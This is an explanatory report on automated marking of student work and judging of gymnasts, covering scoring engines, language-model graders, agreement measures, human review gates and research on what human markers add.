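# Automated marking of students and judging of athletes: what human judgement adds, and whether human review can preserve it

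## How automated evaluation works and where a person can step in

Automated evaluation means using software to do some or all of the scoring of a person's work or performance. In education, the software mostly scores writing, such as exam essays, short written answers and coursework. In judged sport, cameras film a routine and software measures it for a panel of judges. Sometimes the software's score is final. In other cases it is a suggested mark, which a reviewer (a teacher, an examiner or a judge) can accept or change. A reviewer's decision to replace the suggested mark is called an override. Critics say automated evaluation displaces the judgement of teachers and judges. The usual answer is that a person will check the result before it counts.

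How much a wrong mark matters depends on its use. Summative assessment produces a mark that counts, such as an exam grade that a university looks at. Formative assessment gives feedback to help the learner improve, such as comments on a draft. Software now does both. Teachers in the United States use AI to write and grade classroom tests, according to *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Peetz Stephens, 2026). Each kind of assessment has a construct, which is the ability or quality that its designers want to measure. For an essay exam, the construct might be the ability to build an argument in writing, and the designers have to decide whether that includes spelling.

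Ellis Page argued for scoring essays by computer in 1966 and published results from his program, Project Essay Grade, in 1968, but computing was too expensive and he set the work aside for about two decades. Commercial engines arrived at the end of the 1990s, including e-rater, which the American testing organisation ETS first used commercially in 1999. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a public competition to predict human scores on thousands of essays, and critics disputed the claim that the machines had proved as reliable as people. Later systems used neural networks and then large language models, which can score from written instructions alone. As of September 2026, Texas uses an automated engine to score the longer written answers in its state tests, and people review at least a quarter of the scores, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts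 seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). England's exam regulator, Ofqual (2026), does not accept AI as the sole means of awarding marks.

### An essay and a trained scoring engine

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how preparation for scoring an eighth-grader's essay on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) starts well before the exam. The agency first tries each new question on students in a field test that does not affect their results. Educators then choose anchor responses, which are real answers that clearly show what each point on the rubric looks like. The rubric, a written statement of what earns which mark, gives essays up to 3 points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to 2 for language conventions. Human scorers study the anchors, practise on further answers, and must pass a qualification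 set before they may score any student.

The engine also learns from field-test answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency gathered 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. From each response the software computes features, which are numbers that describe the text. An agency spokesperson told the Gatesville Messenger that the features include measures of syntax, spelling, text complexity, paragraphing and sentence variation, along with others that relate to meaning. A statistical model then connects the features to the marks that people gave. In its plainest form, which early engines used, the model is a weighted sum:

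predicted mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, such as the number of spelling errors per hundred words. Each b is a weight, and the fitting procedure chooses weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the human marks. Many engines use more complicated models for the same purpose, to predict the mark a trained scorer would give. Before the Texas engine scores a real exam, the agency runs it on marked answers it has not processed and requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another.

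The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and language arts tests, describes what happens when a student submits an essay on exam day and the engine scores it. An essay of fewer than nine words gets a zero and no further scoring. For the rest, the engine also produces a confidence value, an estimate of how likely its score is to match an expert's. The system then sends about a quarter of all answers to human scorers: roughly 10% drawn at random, plus answers with unusual patterns, such as vocabulary that the training answers lacked, and answers whose confidence value falls in the lowest tenth. The human scorers do not see the engine's score, and theirs becomes the final one.

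Because students change from year to year, the contractors make a second pass during the scoring period. They retrain the engine on the random sample from the current exam, rescore every answer, and send any newly doubtful ones to people. The resulting score of record goes to the school district in the student's report. In spring 2024 the state scored about 9.7 million answers this way, and about 72% of them got their final score from the engine alone. This saved a lot of labour. The Texas Tribune reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

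### The same task for a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, needs no marked essays to start. Its developers have already trained it on an enormous body of text, and the examiner instructs it in ordinary words through a prompt. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,545 essays from Estonia's 2024 trial exams. The Estonian rubric has nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. For each criterion, the researchers sent the model a separate prompt containing the student's task, a description of what earns each score, and the essay. The model had to write out its reasoning and then give a score. Separate prompts kept one criterion from affecting another, and the nine scores added up to the suggested mark.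 Scoring the whole ninth-year set cost about $20 on GPT-4.1, one of the models they tried.

The same team built a scorer of the older type for the five criteria that concern language. They computed 108 features and used a selection procedure to keep the useful ones. The punctuation score for ninth-year essays needed only three: how often a correction tool added a missing mark, removed an unnecessary one, or replaced a wrong one. An examiner can at least list what went into that score, but nobody can do this for a language model's score, and any reasons the model gives are further output that somebody has to check. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) asked an early version of GPT-4 to give reasons along with its scores on essays from three standardised tests. Content experts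 found the reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed.

A trained engine also gives the same essay the same mark every time, which a language model may not do. Casabianca and colleagues set GPT-4's randomness to zero, but its scores still varied between runs, while a Llama model they had trained further on the task was perfectly consistent. An examiner who rents a model online also does not control when the supplier withdraws a version. But Williamson points out in *Principles of AI use in marking*, an Ofqual working paper of January 2026, that an engine trained on human marks can pick up the markers' biases. A prompted model avoids that source of bias, though it may carry biases from its other training data.

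### A gymnastics element, in outline

In gymnastics the software starts from pictures. Suppose the gymnast performs a split leap. Cameras film it from several sides, and software locates the joints in each frame and works out where they are in space. Three joints give an angle. If u is the line from the hip to one knee and v the line from the hip to the other, the angle θ between the thighs follows from

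cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The software tracks these angles through the movement and compares the sequence with the definitions in the sport's rulebook to recognise the element as a split leap. The widest angle also shows the panel how far the legs fell short of a full split. The Judging Support System in gymnastics works in roughly this way. A rulebook can define a split by its angle, so measuring the angle comes very close to measuring the split itself, whereas no feature of an essay corresponds as closely to the quality of its argument.

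### Agreement between a machine and an examiner

Developers usually judge a scoring program by how closely its marks match those given by people. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of scripts with identical marks. It treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference. Here are ten invented essays, marked from 1 to 5 by an examiner and two machines.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
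|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Machine B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both machines match the examiner on six essays out of ten, so exact agreement is 60% for each. But A's misses are all by one point, and B gave top marks to one of the two weakest essays. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) captures the difference, because it squares each gap before averaging:

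QWK = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap if the same marks were paired at random)

Perfect agreement gives a QWK of 1, and random pairing gives 0. The squared gaps add up to 4 for machine A, an average of 0.4, and to 40 for machine B, an average of 4. Both machines give each mark twice, as the examiner does, and random pairing of such marks gives an average squared gap of 4. So A has a QWK of 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90, and B has 1 − 4/4 = 0. Although B is right six times in ten, its QWK is no better than random pairing would give.

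Casabianca and colleagues compared e-rater with GPT-4 on 246 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The two programs gave identical marks to 50% of the essays and marks one point apart to 47%, but the QWK was only 0.54. The average squared gap, calculated from the published cross-table, was about 0.60, compared with 1.30 for random pairing. Much of the gap came from essays to which e-rater gave a 4 and GPT-4 a 3.

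A machine can reach a high QWK without measuring the quality of the writing. Suppose machine A only counts words. If the better writers that year also wrote longer essays, its marks will track the examiner's closely enough to give a QWK of 0.90. The next year's students hear about this and pad their essays, and the marks no longer agree. No one could have predicted this from the first year's figures. Casabianca and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. On a small set of 123 TOEFL essays, the average of two programs' scores correlated at 0.84 with a second human rating, while the two human ratings correlated with each other at only 0.70. They did not conclude that the programs were better markers. They wrote that the result does not show that the scores agree for appropriate reasons, and that a person still has to evaluate the scores.

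The human marks are also an uncertain standard. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people mark each essay separately, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that this happened to 8.5% of 7,672 essays in 2024. A program that matches such marks closely may have copied the examiners' faults along with their judgement. Williamson therefore does not consider agreement enough and asks for evidence that the marks reflect what the test is meant to measure. Experts can provide some of this evidence by reading scripts at every score level and judging whether each deserved its mark.

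### Five places for a person

A supervision gate is a point in the scoring process that a result cannot pass until a person with the power to change it has examined it. People also write the rubric, choose the anchors and approve the engine. Those decisions affect every mark, but they are not gates because no individual student's result is held back for them. There are five kinds of gate.

| Gate | What happens | Place on the essay's route |
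|---|---|---|
| Review of every mark | A reviewer looks at each essay with its suggested mark, then accepts or overrides it | After the machine scores, before release, for all essays |
| Independent double marking | A person marks the essay without seeing the machine's mark; a rule combines the two, and another person settles large gaps | Alongside the machine's scoring, before release |
| Random sampling | A person examines a share of essays drawn by chance | After the machine scores, before release, for that share |
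| Escalation | A signal of doubt, such as low confidence or disagreement between models, sends an essay to a person | After the machine scores, before release, for the flagged essays |
| Challenge | The student or school asks for another examination of the result | After release |

Working systems mix these forms of review. Texas combines random sampling with escalation, which cover different failures. Escalation can catch only essays that set off the signal. If the engine gives a wrong score with a high confidence value, a person will read the essay before release only if it falls in the random sample, a chance of about one in ten. The Texas scorers work blind, as in double marking, but their score replaces the engine's rather than being combined with it. Strictly speaking, this is not an override either, since the scorer never sees a suggested mark to reject.

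Karjus and colleagues sketch two possible designs for Estonia. The first is independent double marking, which keeps the existing pair of markers but makes one of them a machine, with a human moderator for large discrepancies. Every essay still has a human reader. The second is escalation, in which the machine scores first and human assessors focus on borderline essays and those with conflicting scores. This saves more labour because many essays may get no close human reading.

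A challenge is the only form of human review that the person evaluated, or their school or team, can start. In Texas, a parent or district official who doubts a score can have the district request a rescore by a human scorer, for a fee that the agency waives if the score changes. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reported that about one-third of the scores the Dallas district sent back went up. Districts have good reason to pick scores that look wrong, so this share is not an estimate of the engine's error rate. Some corrected marks in the news did not involve the engine. About 27,200 Texas students gained credit in the 2026 review for typed answers of a word, a number or a phrase, none of which the engine had scored.

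## What human evaluators contribute, and what may be lost

The "human element" that opponents often say automated evaluation removes covers several different things, so someone designing a supervision gate cannot test for it without separating them. Some affect the mark, others are part of the relationship between the evaluator and the person evaluated, and one is a benefit to the evaluator, who learns from reading the work. A gate that lets a reviewer correct wrong marks can protect the qualities that affect the mark, but a student whose marks are all correct may still have had no person read their work.

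### A list that can be checked

Interpretation means working out what the person was trying to do. An examiner can see that a clumsy sentence makes a good point. When a leap falls short, a gymnastics judge has to decide which element it was and whether it still counts. Judging artistry also takes interpretation.

Evaluators also apply tacit standards, which they cannot fully put into words. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that experienced teachers judge how coherent an argument is before they turn to the formal criteria. A football scout may likewise rate a young player highly before being able to explain why.

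When the rules don't cover a piece of good work, somebody has to decide how much credit to give it, and people are not always generous. A mathematics student may find a valid proof that is not in the mark scheme. At the 2019 world gymnastics championships, Simone Biles introduced a new dismount from the beam, and a committee of the sport's international federation had to decide its value. The committee gave it a lower value than Biles thought fair, partly because it worried about the safety of gymnasts who might copy her.

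Evaluators can also make allowance for circumstances. A teacher may set aside a weak essay written in the week a student's parent died. At the Sydney Olympics in 2000, the organisers set the women's vault 5 centimetres too low. A gymnast noticed, and officials let the affected competitors vault again. In a national exam, the marker usually knows nothing about a candidate's circumstances, so a separate office has to make any allowance. Replacing that marker with software would not change this.

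Human evaluation can give students and athletes someone who has read or watched their work and will answer for the judgement. A student can ask her teacher why an essay got a 2. In figure skating, after a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped disclosing which judge had given which score. In 2016 it voted to disclose this again.

Evaluators also learn from the work they assess. A teacher who reads thirty essays on the causes of a war may find that half the class has confused two treaties, and can teach the point again. A coach who scores her own squad's routines may find the same fault in several gymnasts.

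| Quality | Where it resides | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The mark | Experts reread awkwardly written scripts and compare their marks with the released ones |
| Tacit standards | The mark | Experts compare scripts with equal marks, to see whether they agree that one is better |
| Credit for the unexpected | The mark | Someone adds strong but unusual answers to the batch and sees what marks they get |
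| Allowance for circumstances | The mark | A named person has the power to make the allowance, and records show its use |
| Being read by someone answerable | The relation | The student can find out who read the work, and that person can explain the mark |
| What marking teaches | The evaluator | The teacher can describe the class's common mistakes without the software's summary |

### The argument that automation displaces teacher judgement

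Much of the theory behind this complaint comes from the philosopher of education Gert Biesta. His chapter *How does a competent teacher become a good teacher?* (2015) is about teacher training, which many countries now organise around lists of competences. Biesta accepts that teachers need to be competent, but says they must also judge which of their abilities to use with particular students at a particular stage of their education. He summarises this as "good teaching = competences + judgement". A longer list would not remove the need for judgement, because a list can cover only situations that are already known.

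Biesta also argues that education has purposes in three domains. Qualification gives students knowledge and skills, socialisation brings them into existing traditions and ways of doing things, and subjectification affects them as persons, for example in their autonomy or compassion. A comment on an essay can touch all three. If a teacher writes that a paragraph has no evidence, the next essay may improve, but an anxious student may also conclude that she cannot write. Someone has to decide which matters more for her at that moment. In *The future of teacher education*, Biesta says the capacity for such judgements is a quality of the person that scientific evidence cannot replace. Elsewhere he counts the attempt to replace it among the trends that undermine teaching as a profession.

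Stephen Wheeler, a learning technologist at the University of Manchester, applies these ideas to marking in *AI, Assessment, and the Automation of Judgement* (2025). He argues that markers interpret a piece of work with some sense of where the student is heading, whereas software recognises patterns and assigns scores from correlations. As institutions automate, teachers spend more of their time reviewing the software's output, dealing with its alerts and approving its comments. Wheeler expects them to lose autonomy because they must fit in with tools they did not design, and to lose skill because institutions stop valuing the slow work of judging. Students also start writing for the algorithm. If he is right, a supervision gate is a poor remedy, since checking the machine's output is the reduced job he objects to. His later essay, *Reimagining Assessment in Practice* (2025), adds that institutions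 that hand judgement to machines also give up the responsibility that goes with it.

In *The Dangers of using AI to Grade*, Watkins, who teaches writing, holds that a response to a student's work depends on somebody having read it. He sees little point in checking a machine's analysis when his own job is to follow how his students develop. He accepts a limited role for AI, and likes one scheme in which students get comments on a draft from classmates and an AI tool, assess both sets and then revise. He also grants that automation would make sense if universities existed only to rank students.

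These are arguments rather than measurements, and they are stronger for some kinds of marking than for others. Biesta writes about decisions for students whom the teacher knows. The marker of an anonymous exam script does not know the student, so automation displaces less of the judgement he describes, although the marker's interpretation may still be lost. His argument applies fully to coursework and comments on drafts. Wheeler concedes that human judgement can be biased and inconsistent, but replies that a teacher can be held to account through discussion and can revise a judgement. That works only when the student can reach the marker, and exam candidates mostly cannot.

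### The 2020 A-level grades

In the summer of 2020, a formula overruled teachers across England. Because of the pandemic, the government had cancelled A-levels, the exams that most school-leavers there use to enter university. Schools instead submitted the grade that teachers thought each student would most likely have achieved, along with a ranking of the students in each subject.

Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous overall and designed a formula to keep results close to those of earlier years. For each grade in each subject, it estimated the share of a school's students who should receive it:

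share = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade over the previous three years. The term q is the share of this year's students predicted to get it based on their earlier exam results, and p is the same prediction for the school's previous students. The factor r is the proportion of this year's students who had earlier results available. The exam boards then assigned grades by going down the teachers' ranking. The grades that teachers had proposed did not count in a subject with more than 15 students. They counted partly in smaller groups and fully in groups of five or fewer.

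Suppose nobody at a school had got an A* in chemistry for three years, and this year's group had done about as well in earlier exams as the previous groups. Then C is 0 and q equals p, so the share of A* grades is 0. The top-ranked student cannot get an A*, however good she is.

When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, according to Ofqual. The formula had lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three. Independent schools, which tend to have smaller groups, did better than most. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points on the year before, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

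Students protested, and four days later Ofqual gave way. Each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, said that the approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence, and that appeals would have burdened teachers preparing for a new term. He did not claim that the teachers' grades were more accurate, and there was reason to doubt that they were, since about 38% of entries got an A or A* after the change, compared with about 25% in 2019.

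The formula's only information about a student's own work was her place in a ranking, so it could not credit an outstanding student at a school with poor past results. Essay-scoring software does at least process what the student wrote, so the events of 2020 reveal little about how well it marks. They do show how people may react when nobody can explain a student's grade from her own work.

### The case against relying on human judgement

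Human marks vary even when the marker has no reason to be generous. In *Marking consistency metrics* (2018), Ofqual estimated candidates' chances of getting the grade that a senior examiner's marking would have given them. The chance was about 96% in one mathematics qualification and about 52% in one that combined English language and literature. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same assessor gave the same work different scores at different times, even with a detailed rubric. They attribute part of this to the halo effect, in which a marker's earlier judgements influence the next one.

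Some of the variation depends on who the student is. David Quinn (2020) asked teachers in the United States to rate a young child's piece of writing. Teachers saw the same text, except for details suggesting that the author was either Black or White. They were about 5 percentage points less likely to rate the writing as at or above grade level when the details suggested a Black author. When they used a rubric with clearly defined criteria, Quinn found no evidence of a difference. This suggests that clearer criteria can reduce bias even when people still do the marking.

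Software does not remove the problem either. Sparks reports in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (2026) that Mei Tan and Lena Phalen of Stanford asked four language models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, then attached randomly chosen descriptions of the writer to the same essays. One model encouraged a student described as high-achieving to address counterarguments, but gave a student described as struggling spelling corrections and a rewritten sentence. The study examined comments rather than marks, and the models were GPT-4o and older or smaller ones, so newer systems may behave differently. Even so, it weakens the hope that software given a description of a student will make sensible allowance for the student's circumstances.

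Research in psychology poses a broader challenge to expert judgement. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a fixed formula, on matters such as how patients would respond to treatment or how students would do at college. The formula did as well as the experts or better in nearly every study. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such comparisons and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, while experts did clearly better in only a handful. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that combining information about job applicants by formula gave a result that correlated at 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts combined it in their heads.

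Inconsistency explains part of the gap. Suppose that an expert's rating has two parts:

rating = F + e

F is a fixed weighted sum of the information, like the sum in an early essay engine. The remainder, e, is whatever else moved the expert that day, such as tiredness or the candidate before. If e is unrelated to F and to the outcome, then

correlation of rating with outcome = (correlation of F with outcome) × √(variance of F / variance of rating)

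A formula that imitates an expert can predict an outcome better than the expert does, because it leaves out the expert's random errors. Suppose the part of the expert's ratings that a formula can reproduce accounts for 80% of their variance and correlates at 0.50 with the outcome. If the rest is random error, the expert's own ratings will correlate with the outcome at only about 0.45. Lewis Goldberg tested this idea in 1970 by building formulas that imitated individual clinicians' diagnoses. The formulas usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians did. An essay engine trained on human marks could improve on an individual marker in the same way.

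But e may also contain valid information that the formula leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula will predict that he goes tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. In marking, unexpected answers and unusual circumstances are exceptions of this kind. An expert who overruled the formula only in such cases would do better than either the formula or an expert working alone. However, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that experts left to themselves find too many exceptions.

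Sports clubs face the same choice when they select young athletes. Ruud den Hartigh and colleagues (2018) argued from research on hiring that clubs would predict better with rules fixed in advance than with a coach's overall impression. Roland Sieghartsleitner and colleagues (2019) compared how well coaches' ratings and test data predicted which of more than a hundred young Swiss footballers would succeed at under-19 level. The two together predicted success better than either did alone. This suggests that the coaches saw something the tests did not measure, but it does not show that coaches should combine the information in their heads, since a club could enter their ratings into a formula along with the test data.

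This research bears mainly on tacit standards. An expert's feel for quality may be real but still lead to worse decisions than a simple rule, because the expert applies it inconsistently. The research bears less on interpretation, because the formulas often used information that people had already interpreted, such as interview ratings. Its implications for unexpected work and unusual circumstances are mixed, since experts can spot exceptions that a formula misses but also see exceptions that are not there. The research also tests predictions, such as how well a job applicant will later perform, whereas no later event reveals what an essay was worth. It does not address whether students need a reader or whether teachers learn from marking.

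### Being read by someone

Avvenire's *Gli studenti non vogliono compiti corretti dall'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) summarises an account by Claudia Muellauer, a secondary school teacher in Austria, from a UNESCO collection of essays. Muellauer had a chatbot draft comments on her students' work, then deleted the irrelevant ones, added encouragement and rewrote passages in her own words. Marking an essay this way took her fifteen or twenty minutes instead of five. After a student remarked that the corrections looked like ChatGPT's, the class told her that they wanted her to read their work. They took the use of AI as a sign of her absence and ignored many of the comments. Explaining her method helped only a little. Although she had reviewed everything, her students could not recognise her attention in the comments.

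Other students have reacted differently. *Can automation make feedback feel more human?* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes interviews with students and markers at King's College London about a system of standardised feedback. Students often found the feedback personal because it dealt with their own answers and referred clearly to the criteria. The markers knew how much that impression depended on shared rubrics and editable templates, which still left room for their discretion.

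Interviews and one teacher's account cannot separate the effect of the comments from the effect of knowing who wrote them. In *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, Liu and Shi (2026) come closer with an experiment that randomly assigned 312 undergraduates in a first-year writing course at one university to three groups. Each student spent 45 minutes writing an essay of about 400 words on whether universities should require a course in AI. A week later, one group received comments from a language model, Qwen2.5, and another from an experienced instructor who had spent about 15 minutes on each essay. A control group was only told to review the essay. Students knew where their comments came from. They had 15 minutes to read and, after a questionnaire, 40 minutes to revise.

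The researchers matched the two kinds of feedback, which followed the same rubric and averaged about 300 words. Two trained raters scored the drafts and revisions without knowing whether a text was a draft or a revision, or which group the student was in. The analysis covered the 287 students who finished the revision and passed an attention check.

| Group | Students | Revised essay (adjusted mean, out of 100) | Average change from first draft | Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) |
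|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | 96 | 54.70 | −7.09 | 4.90 |
| Teacher feedback | 94 | 54.58 | −7.04 | 5.16 |
| No substantial feedback | 97 | 48.28 | −13.24 | 4.61 |

The groups that received AI or teacher feedback both outscored the control group by about 0.6 standard deviations. They differed from each other by only 0.12 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.43 to 2.68. Liu and Shi had decided beforehand that a gap of less than about 3.7 points would not matter for teaching, so they counted the two as equivalent. They could not show equivalence under a much stricter limit.

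Revised essays scored lower than first drafts in all three groups, though the feedback made the decline smaller. Liu and Shi suggest that students ran out of time to finish their changes and had little reason to try hard, since course credit depended only on attendance. That makes the experiment a weak test of how much either kind of feedback helps students who care about the result.

Motivation differed more. Students with teacher feedback were more inclined to say they would enjoy such a task again, by 0.31 standard deviations. Students rated the AI's comments just as useful as the teacher's (4.82 and 4.80 out of 7), but felt less connected to the AI than to the teacher (4.12 compared with 4.65). The connection scale included a statement that the feedback made the student feel someone cared about their writing. Connection statistically accounted for the difference in motivation, but the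 researchers measured both at the same time, so they could not establish that one caused the other.

The experiment covered one round of feedback from one teacher at one university, and the researchers did not preregister it. Because all the comments followed a common form, it did not test what a teacher might add by departing from the rubric for a student she knows. The researchers also did not track whether the more motivated students went on to write more.

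The comments themselves may also matter more than this result suggests. *Teacher peer or AI* (Weidlich, 2025) compared feedback from teachers, fellow students and a language model without telling students which they had received. The teachers' feedback improved the scientific argument and formal quality of the work most, while the language model's feedback improved the work least overall. Yet students rated the teachers' comments as less fair and harder to accept, and were less willing to revise their work in response. Liu and Shi's students, who knew the source, felt closer to the teacher. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but it seems plausible that students accept criticism more easily from a person they know is paying attention. If so, students need to know that a person has read their work.

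A person can also stay in charge while software drafts the comments. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 354 students in a large economics course. A tool suggested feedback that followed the rubric, and teaching assistants decided what to keep, edit or discard. Students who received this feedback revised their essays better than those who got feedback from people alone. But Muellauer worked in a similar way and her students still felt unread, so better revisions do not show whether the relation between teacher and student has been preserved.

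### What marking teaches the marker

Researchers interviewed by The Hechinger Report worry that the teaching of writing will suffer if teachers leave too much feedback to ChatGPT, because teachers need to see their students' progress and common mistakes. No experiment described here has measured such a loss. It would be easy to miss, because the marks might be accurate and the comments useful even if the teacher planned the next lesson without knowing what had gone wrong in the last one.

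Software can report the most common errors in a class, and perhaps count them more reliably than a tired teacher, but it reports only the errors it was designed to find. A teacher reading the essays may notice that several students have misunderstood the question in the same odd way, or that a quiet student has begun to question what her sources say.

How much may be lost depends on who did the marking before. The temporary scorers whom Texas hired for its state tests were not hired to teach the students whose essays they read, so replacing them has little effect on teaching. In New Zealand, marking also serves as professional learning for teachers, and in ordinary coursework the marker usually teaches the next lesson. A reviewer who reads only flagged essays will learn about unusual cases but may lose sight of what the rest of the class can do.

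## Which student work a machine can mark

Software marks best when an examiner can say in advance what a right answer looks like. It does worse when it has to give partial credit for unfinished reasoning or judge the quality of an argument. The type of task is only a rough guide, since the same model can mark one exam as well as a person and the next one badly. The table gives a starting point for work whose marks count, provided the institution has tested the software on its own students' scripts and a supervision gate follows the marking.

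| Kind of work | Software may suggest marks for | A person should mark from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | Answers with a known set of acceptable contents | Drawings and diagrams |
| Structured mathematics | Calculations with a standard method | Proofs, and questions with many marks for partial reasoning |
| Code | Exercises with a reference solution and a detailed mark scheme | Tasks that have neither |
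| Essays | Drafts, or a second opinion on a mark a person has already given | University and school-leaving essays |

### Short factual answers

*Seeing the Big Picture* (Henkel, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models that can process images mark 288 handwritten arithmetic answers by middle-school students in Ghana. The models were right about 95% of the time, close to human accuracy, though they occasionally made mistakes that a teacher would be unlikely to make. In a second experiment, where the models assessed students' drawings, agreement with the correct scores fell to a kappa of 0.20. When people first described the drawings in words, kappa rose to 0.47, about the level at which people agreed with each other, so most of the difficulty lay in interpreting the pictures.

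When models mark typed answers, they agree with human markers nearly as closely as human markers agree with each other, but do not always match that level. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) covers 1,200 student answers at four levels of difficulty. Marks from the best model, a version of Gemini given a structured rubric, had a correlation of 0.888 with the human marks, while the correlation between human markers was 0.949. Agreement was highest at the simplest level, and every model did better with the rubric.

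The Lebanese news site Libnanews (2026) describes a study of 3,080 short answers by 271 students in four American political science courses. Teachers marked some answers first. GPT-4 then marked about 88% of the answers, using the question, the criteria and the teachers' marked examples. On several measures, its marking resembled the teachers'. Few students asked for a person to re-mark their work, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because students may not notice a wrong mark or may not think it worth challenging.

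### Structured mathematics

In mathematics and physics, many marks go to the working, and models mark correct working much more accurately than flawed working. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), several models marked perfect handwritten solutions with almost no error but made much larger errors on imperfect ones. An examiner still can't trust every full mark the software gives, because this result concerns solutions that people already knew to be perfect. If the software gives full marks to a flawed solution, an examiner who checks only the lower marks will miss it.

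Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, tested GPT-5 as a marker on a large first-year exam. It agreed with teaching assistants closely enough for low-stakes feedback but not for high-stakes marking. It reached human-level accuracy only under strict settings that left about 70% of the items for people to mark.

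Proofs are harder still for a machine to mark. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time. On one part that depended on earlier parts of the same problem, the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of solutions and with the model on only 33%. The model marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's. A student with a valid but unexpected proof therefore has good reason to want a human marker.

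The instructions also affect how much partial credit a model gives. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six 2026 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mark about 28 discrete mathematics scripts. A strict prompt told the models to require explicit evidence and complete justification. Sapkota and Murshed found it too harsh, so they added a second prompt telling the models to give credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation or wording. The second prompt brought every model's marks closer to the human marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average gap from the human exam totals fell from 12.7 points to 8.0.

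However, the correlation between Gemini's totals and the human ones also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so the more generous prompt may have given better marks but a worse ranking. The sample of 28 scripts is too small to be sure, since an observed correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value between about 0.26 and 0.78. The researchers wrote the second prompt after seeing how the first performed, so its advantage also needs to be tested on new scripts.

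Libnanews also reports on a study of mathematical reasoning by 196 pupils in Şırnak, Turkey. Four tools, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same mark as the teachers only about three times in ten. Teachers also disagree with each other, so the remaining marks were not all wrong. But some tools credited pupils with reasoning that was not in their answers. A reviewer would catch this only by reading the pupils' working.

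### Code

Machine marking has had its best results with code. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) compared machine and human marks on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked each student's work independently, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human totals by 1.64 points.

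That comparison favours the machine, because averaging two markers cancels some of their errors. If the markers' errors are independent and equally large, a third human marker would differ from the average by

2.61 × √(3/4) ≈ 2.26 points

Gemini still does better than this. The researchers also tested the models in place of a third marker. Two Gemini models did better than a human marker, and GPT-5.5 did about as well as one.

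The same study shows that an instructor can easily spoil such a result through the wording of the prompt. The normal prompt told the model to be strict but fair. Another told it to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit if the task did not run correctly. With that prompt, 14 of 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had average errors of 8 points or more, and three gave almost every student zero. Commercial models did better, but GPT-5.5's average error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points.

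The second exam, in machine learning, was taken by 1,038 students. The harsh prompt made seven of the 17 open models more accurate on this exam, because they had been marking it too generously. Under the normal prompt, a model's accuracy on one exam did not predict its accuracy on the other, so an instructor could not have relied on the first exam's results to choose an open model for the second.

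Other results on code are much worse. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) compared AI and human scores for 79 submissions in an engineering course and found no significant correlation (−0.18). The AI's average score was about 60, compared with 81 for the human markers. The two sets of scores had similar distributions, each with a tail of low marks. Students can rank differently in two similar distributions, though the researchers took the similarity as a sign that the AI and the human markers recognised similar levels of quality.

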